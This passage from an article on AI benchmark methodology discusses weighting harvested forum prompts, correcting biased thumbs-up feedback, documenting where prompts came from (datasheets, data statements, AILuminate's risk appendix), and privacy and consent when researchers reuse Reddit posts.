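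Weighting is more reliable when researchers have the complete set they are trying to match. In their study of writing styles, Truong and colleagues had to discard some rewritten questions, and hard questions were more likely to be discarded. They sorted the original questions into ten levels of difficulty and weighted the remaining rewrites so that each level had its original share. They knew those shares exactly because they still had every original question.

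Even then, weighting by one characteristic may remove little of the bias. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, tested this in a case where they knew the right answer. They gave 1,000 arithmetic problems to the model GLM-5.3, then changed an intermediate value in each and checked whether the model's answer changed correctly. It did so for 50.7% of all problems, but for 58.1% of those it had originally solved. Studying only correctly solved problems, as some researchers do, would have inflated the result by 7.4 percentage points.

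Pan and Pan tried to correct the higher figure by weighting the solved problems by number of operations, a rough measure of difficulty. This removed only 23% to 34% of the gap, depending on how they estimated the weights. Solved and unsolved problems evidently differed in ways that the number of operations did not capture.

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) combines weights with automated ratings, and its margins of error can remain valid even if the model used to calculate the weights is wrong. The method would not correct for differences between people who post and people who don't that neither the weights nor the ratings reflect.

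### Correcting sparse user feedback

Companies face a similar problem with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's replies, because few people press them and dissatisfied people are more likely to. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, developed a correction and tested it on simulated feedback.

The researchers started with 20,000 replies that GPT-4 had already scored. They counted scores of at least 7 out of 10 as satisfactory, which gave a true satisfaction rate of 62.5%. Software sorted the prompts into 18 topics. The researchers then simulated users who responded more often on some topics than others, and more often when dissatisfied. When dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely to respond, only 26.2% of the feedback was positive. Weighting by topic raised the estimate to 37.9%, still far below the true rate.

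Weighting by topic can't remove the rest of the bias because satisfaction affects who responds within each topic. Suppose 1,000 conversations about recipes produce 50 thumbs-up and 50 thumbs-down. This could mean that half the users were satisfied and 10% of each group responded. It could also mean that 80% were satisfied, and that 6.25% of satisfied users and 25% of dissatisfied users responded.

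Morandi and Viswanathan choose between such explanations by adding assumptions about how people use the buttons. Their model assumes that around 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond, though both figures can vary. These assumptions raised the estimate to 54.8%. The table shows each method's error, in percentage points, as the simulated bias grew.

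| Dissatisfied users respond up to | Raw feedback | Weighted by topic | With added assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 times as often | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 times as often | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 times as often | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

When satisfaction had no effect on who responded, weighting by topic worked almost perfectly, but the added assumptions made the estimate less accurate than the raw feedback. Those assumptions helped a lot when the bias was large. A company therefore needs some idea of how its users behave before choosing a method.

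The test was also favourable to the method because the assumed 7% is exactly the average response rate that the simulation used for satisfied users. The method could do worse on a real service. In 50 repetitions, its 95% intervals always contained the true rate, but they were typically about 40 percentage points wide. The sorting software failed to assign 49% of the replies to a topic, and the researchers left these out, so the corrected estimate doesn't cover them.

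This method would be hard to apply to posts collected from a forum. A company knows how many conversations each topic had, including those without feedback, but a forum shows only the posts. Even an accurate satisfaction rate would not measure how often the chatbot was sycophantic, because users often like being flattered.

### Where the real shares could come from

*Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper about visibility in AI-generated answers, distinguishes between weights based on chances of selection in a survey, frequencies in logs, and the researcher's own priorities. A benchmark builder using priorities may reasonably count one prompt from someone in crisis as much as a hundred about recipes. The resulting score reflects what the builder cares about and does not estimate how often failures occur.

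The paper also warns that removing duplicates changes what the weights mean. If 10,000 people type "hi" and the researcher keeps one copy, the data no longer show how often people send greetings. Builders should therefore calculate shares before they remove duplicates.

Companies' usage studies are the most direct source for the share of conversations on each topic. But their categories are often too broad, and they seldom report what a benchmark builder might most want to know, such as how many conversations come from people who post on forums.

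Population surveys can reach people who are missing from a company's logs. Pew Research Center (2026), for example, asked 3,488 US adults about using chatbots for health. But surveys usually count people, not conversations. If heavy users were 1% of people but had 5% of the conversations, a benchmark builder who weighted them at 1% would get a rate of 10.3% instead of 11.5%. People may also misremember how often they use a chatbot.

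Donated chat histories can connect the two, because researchers can survey the donors and count their conversations, although the histories may need weighting too.

No single source is likely to cover every characteristic. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy had this problem with American adults, since the main census survey has no questions about religion or voter registration. They combined several surveys into one file and used the questions the surveys shared to predict the missing answers. A benchmark builder could take topics from a usage study and ages from a population survey, but both would have to describe the same users.

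Combining sources also shows where they disagree. Practical guidance, for example, was about twice as common in OpenAI's private logs as in the Australian part of WildChat. Ni and colleagues found that logs from the Chatbot Arena website were more technical than web queries or ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations shared by users. They suggest that ShareGPT was closer to web queries because ChatGPT had far more users than Chatbot Arena, although a large group of users can still be a biased sample.

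When sources differ, a builder can calculate the weighted rate with each and report the range. The table shows weighted rates for the 400 prompts, with the failure rate for heavy users kept at 40% and different failure rates for occasional users who never post. Those who never post are again assumed to have nearly all of the occasional users' conversations.

| Heavy users' share of conversations | Non-posters fail at 4% | Non-posters fail at 10% | Non-posters fail at 16% |
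|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.1% | 10.9% | 16.7% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 11.5% | 17.2% |
| 15% | 9.4% | 14.5% | 19.6% |

Raising heavy users' share from 3% to 15% adds about 3 or 4 points to the result, while raising the failure rate for non-posters from 4% to 16% adds at least 10. Better usage statistics would resolve only the first, smaller uncertainty.

Comparing the conversations of people who post with those of people who don't, as suggested earlier, would address the larger one. With about 280 conversations from occasional users in each group, each from a different person, researchers would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 4%.

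## Documenting where prompts came from

When weighting can't remove a bias, a benchmark builder can still tell readers how the prompts got into the benchmark. This helps readers decide what to use the score for, although it doesn't make the score more accurate.

Suppose two papers each report that a model was sycophantic on 12% of 200 prompts. One benchmark builder drew the prompts at random from 2,000 forum posts that matched a search, so the 12% is an estimate for all 2,000 posts, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The other builder picked 200 striking posts by hand. That result still shows that the model is sometimes sycophantic, but the 12% applies only to those 200 prompts. If neither paper described how the prompts were selected, readers couldn't tell which 12% they could apply more widely.

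### Questions that fit, and questions that don't

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with answers to a standard list of questions, as electronic components come with datasheets. Many of the questions apply to harvested prompts, including those about the larger set a sample came from, how the creators checked that it was representative, the sampling strategy and any known sampling probabilities, the dates of the material, and the tasks the data should not be used for.

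The question about the larger set is ambiguous for a benchmark like INTIMA. Its builders could name the 698 posts their search found, all posts on r/ChatGPT, or all messages from people who seek companionship from chatbots. Each answer would be reasonable, but only the last describes a target population. The questions about processing also fit poorly, because their examples are steps such as removing items and processing missing values, and don't include replacing posts with model-written text.

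Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that people who collect data from websites often can't identify the writers or ask for their consent, but suggest that information about the group as a whole may still be available. Pew's polls could supply some of this information for Reddit, but they describe Reddit users in general, not the people who wrote the chosen posts.

Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in 2018 for language datasets, cover who was speaking and to whom in more detail. They describe the speakers' age, gender, native language and social background, and give the number of different speakers. That number would have warned anyone using the hate-speech collection in which one account wrote nearly all the racist tweets. Data statements also describe the situation in which people spoke or wrote, including the intended audience, so a builder would have to state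 that the writers were addressing strangers on a forum, not a chatbot.

The speaker is harder to identify when a model has written the prompt. In INTIMA, a Reddit user had the experience a prompt is based on, a researcher wrote the instruction for generating it, and a language model generated the text. A data statement would need to describe all three.

Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, recommend borrowing practices from archivists, who write down what they want to collect before they look for it and record how they decided what to accept and reject. They contrast this with WebText, the 8 million documents that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. OpenAI took web pages linked from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes, but did not document which subreddits the links came from or when it collected them.

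Jo and Gebru concede that archivists' methods are expensive for very large datasets. This is much less of a problem for a behaviour benchmark, since one person could write, in a few days, a short reason for rejecting each of 645 posts.

### How much benchmarks report

*Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) examined the papers that introduced 30 widely used tests of question answering and reading comprehension. For 29 of the tests, people had written or labelled some of the material. Seventeen of those 29 papers gave no demographic information about these contributors, and none of the 29 gave their age, gender or ethnicity. Half of the 30 papers did not explain how the test's creators chose these contributors.

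In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, Kraft and colleagues found 179 questions containing "he", "man" or "his", and 49 containing "she", "woman", "her" or "hers". The question writers' backgrounds might help explain such imbalances, but the researchers couldn't test this because too few of the papers they audited described the writers.

A short disclaimer can keep readers from assuming that a benchmark's prompts are representative. The GPQA paper, which presents a set of difficult science questions, says its authors don't claim that the questions are representative of those that arise in scientific practice. The builder of a sycophancy benchmark could include a similar disclaimer about requests for personal advice.

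*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy et al., 2024) scored 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, each worth up to 15 points. The average for documentation was 10.1, just above the 10 that the paper considers reasonably good. But this average also covers code comments and software requirements. Representativeness is only one of at least 16 equally weighted documentation criteria, so a benchmark could omit it and still average 14 out of 15. The paper's shorter checklist for developers has an item on data collection but none on representativeness.

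In a much larger audit, *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) found worse documentation. They combined public information about 635 benchmarks, and the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Software extracted the benchmark descriptions from papers and dataset pages, so it may have missed some information the builders had published.

The researchers chose automatic extraction partly because few people have adopted forms they must fill in by hand. Gebru and colleagues, by contrast, did not want datasheets automated, because answering the questions is supposed to make dataset creators think about their choices. For harvested prompts, it makes sense to automate only part of the work. A script can record the search terms and how many posts remain after each filter, but software can't recover the reason for rejecting a post if nobody wrote it down.

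Other recent templates would need some adjustment for harvested prompts. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) contains 27 questions about how an evaluation works. Its options for data sources include existing datasets, crowdsourced data, synthetic data and data from real deployment. INTIMA's builders could accurately choose "synthetic" without telling readers anything about the Reddit posts behind the prompts.

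Documentation also has to reach the people who see the scores. *EvalCards* (2025) suggests that reports of a model's results could link to a separate description of each benchmark. This would help readers who first see a score in a company's announcement rather than in the paper that explains its limits.

### AILuminate's list of its own weaknesses

AILuminate, the safety benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, has unusually frank documentation. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) explain in *AILUMINATE* that three suppliers produced the prompts to order. The official test has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards such as violent crime and defamation, and a practice set has another 12,000. The researchers say using real users' messages would have been almost impossible because of privacy and the nature of the prompts.

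An appendix lists ways in which the benchmark could mislead people, along with possible remedies and whether the developers had adopted them. These entries concern who wrote the prompts and how well they match real use:

| Risk | Possible remedy | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
| Writers favour their own vocabulary and interests | Record writers' demographics and seek prompts from underrepresented groups | No |
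| Prompts don't capture the distribution or variety of real use | Take prompts from systems in real use | No |
| | Take prompts from real users in a realistic laboratory setting | No |
| | Add prompts from peer reviewers or the wider community | No |
| Real messages differ substantially from the benchmark's prompts | Compare the prompts with those from a system in use, and publish the differences | No |

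This list helps readers interpret the benchmark's grades. A system is "Excellent" if at most 0.1% of its responses break the benchmark's rules, but that rate may not hold in real conversations. The rate across ordinary use could be much lower, because all the prompts represent malicious or vulnerable users. Expert attackers, whom the benchmark leaves out, would get unsafe responses much more often.

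The developers checked whether the prompts were realistic. Fifteen volunteers each read 30 to 50 prompts, in four languages. That makes at most 750 readings, equal to about 3% of the number of English prompts alone. Such a check can identify messages that nobody would send, but it can't show how often people send the others.

The appendix also doesn't estimate how much error each risk causes. Readers can ignore prompt writers' vocabulary if it changes the score by half a point, but they can't learn from the list whether it does. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) extends this approach to 26 popular benchmarks, listing 57 ways a benchmark can fail and 196 remedies. All 26 had significant risks in at least one of five areas. This is unsurprising with so many possible faults, and readers still have to work out which ones affect the conclusion they want to draw.

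### A short record for harvested prompts

A record of how builders selected and rewrote forum posts can fit on one page. Here is one for INTIMA, based on its 2025 paper:

| Field | What the paper reports | What it leaves unstated |
|---|---|---|
| **Target population** | People who seek companionship from chatbots | Which products, countries and period |
| **Community and dates** | r/ChatGPT, June 2023 to December 2024 | How the forum's members differ from other people who seek companionship |
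| **Search terms** | "companion" | How many relevant posts the search missed |
| **Counts at each filter** | 698 posts found, 53 chosen, 368 prompts written | Why each of the other 645 posts was unsuitable, and how many people wrote the 53 |
| **Who selected** | The researchers, by hand | How many of them chose posts, and how often they agreed |
| **Rewriting** | Three language models wrote prompts from short instructions, and the researchers edited or removed some | The instruction for one of the 32 behaviours |
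| **Weights** | Almost equal numbers of prompts for each behaviour | How common each behaviour is in real use |
| **Known absences** | None listed, as the paper has no limitations section | People who don't use the keyword, users who post only in other forums, and grief over model updates |
| **Supported conclusions** | Comparisons of how models respond to these prompts | Which comparisons would change with a different mix of behaviours |

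The researchers could fill some of these gaps in minutes, for example by reporting how many people wrote the 53 accounts. If one enthusiast wrote ten of them, that person's habits could have strongly influenced the list of behaviours.

Known absences are harder to list, but members of the community could read a draft of the record and point out what is missing. Someone who had lost a companion to an update would probably have noticed that INTIMA had no prompts about losing one that way.

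The record should also cover consent, preferably next to the details of the community. When Gebru and colleagues tested early versions of their datasheet with companies, teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions that were in a separate section. The researchers therefore moved those questions to the relevant stages of the work.

### Privacy and consent

Readers could check a selection most easily if the builder published a link to every post, but links and exact quotations also lead to the people who wrote the posts. Even if an account doesn't show a real name, its other posts may identify the writer by mentioning a job, a town and an illness. Someone who told a forum about loving a chatbot might not want their employer to find out.

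Rewording a post does not always hide its author. In *Disguising Reddit sources and the efficacy of ethical research* (2022), Joseph Reagle tried to find the posts used in 22 research reports. He located sources for all three reports that quoted posts exactly and for 11 of the 19 that had changed the wording.

Heavier rewriting protects people better, but it can also change how a model responds, as it did in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study. A builder could test both versions privately, then publish only the rewritten posts and both failure rates. If a model failed on 30% of the originals and 22% of the rewrites, readers would know that rewriting had lowered the failure rate by 8 percentage points.

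People may object to having their posts used as benchmark prompts, even if nobody can identify them. Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed 268 Twitter users for *"Participant" Perceptions of Twitter Research Ethics* (2018). Few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and most thought researchers should ask first, although their views depended on the study. Reddit users may be less concerned because they use pseudonyms, but those in support communities may be more protective of what they share.

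Asking authors for permission to use their posts adds another round of self-selection. Suppose 30% of authors agree, and a model fails on 20% of their posts but on 40% of everyone else's. A benchmark made only from posts with permission would give a failure rate of 20%, but the rate for all posts would be 34%. The builder couldn't measure this gap without testing the model on posts whose authors had not agreed. It would still be useful to report how many authors the builder asked and how many agreed.

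Jo and Gebru describe community archives, in which members contribute their own material. On Mukurtu, a system for Indigenous communities, contributors can mark items as sensitive and control who sees them. A benchmark builder could work with a subreddit's moderators in a similar way. Contributors would know how the researchers planned to use their posts and could explain context that an outsider would miss. But a community that wants to defend AI relationships might hold back its members' worst experiences.

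Reddit's rules also limit what researchers can collect. In 2023, the company began charging for heavy use of its data interface and limited access to Pushshift, an archive many researchers had relied on, to moderators. It later set up a programme for academic researchers. Its terms require anyone who stores posts collected through the interface to delete any that users remove from the site.

That requirement protects people who change their minds, but a benchmark made of original posts will shrink over time as a result. The losses are unlikely to be random, since people are presumably more likely to delete posts they regret. A builder can keep the search terms, dates and counts after the posts are gone, and can record the number of deletions each time someone runs the benchmark.
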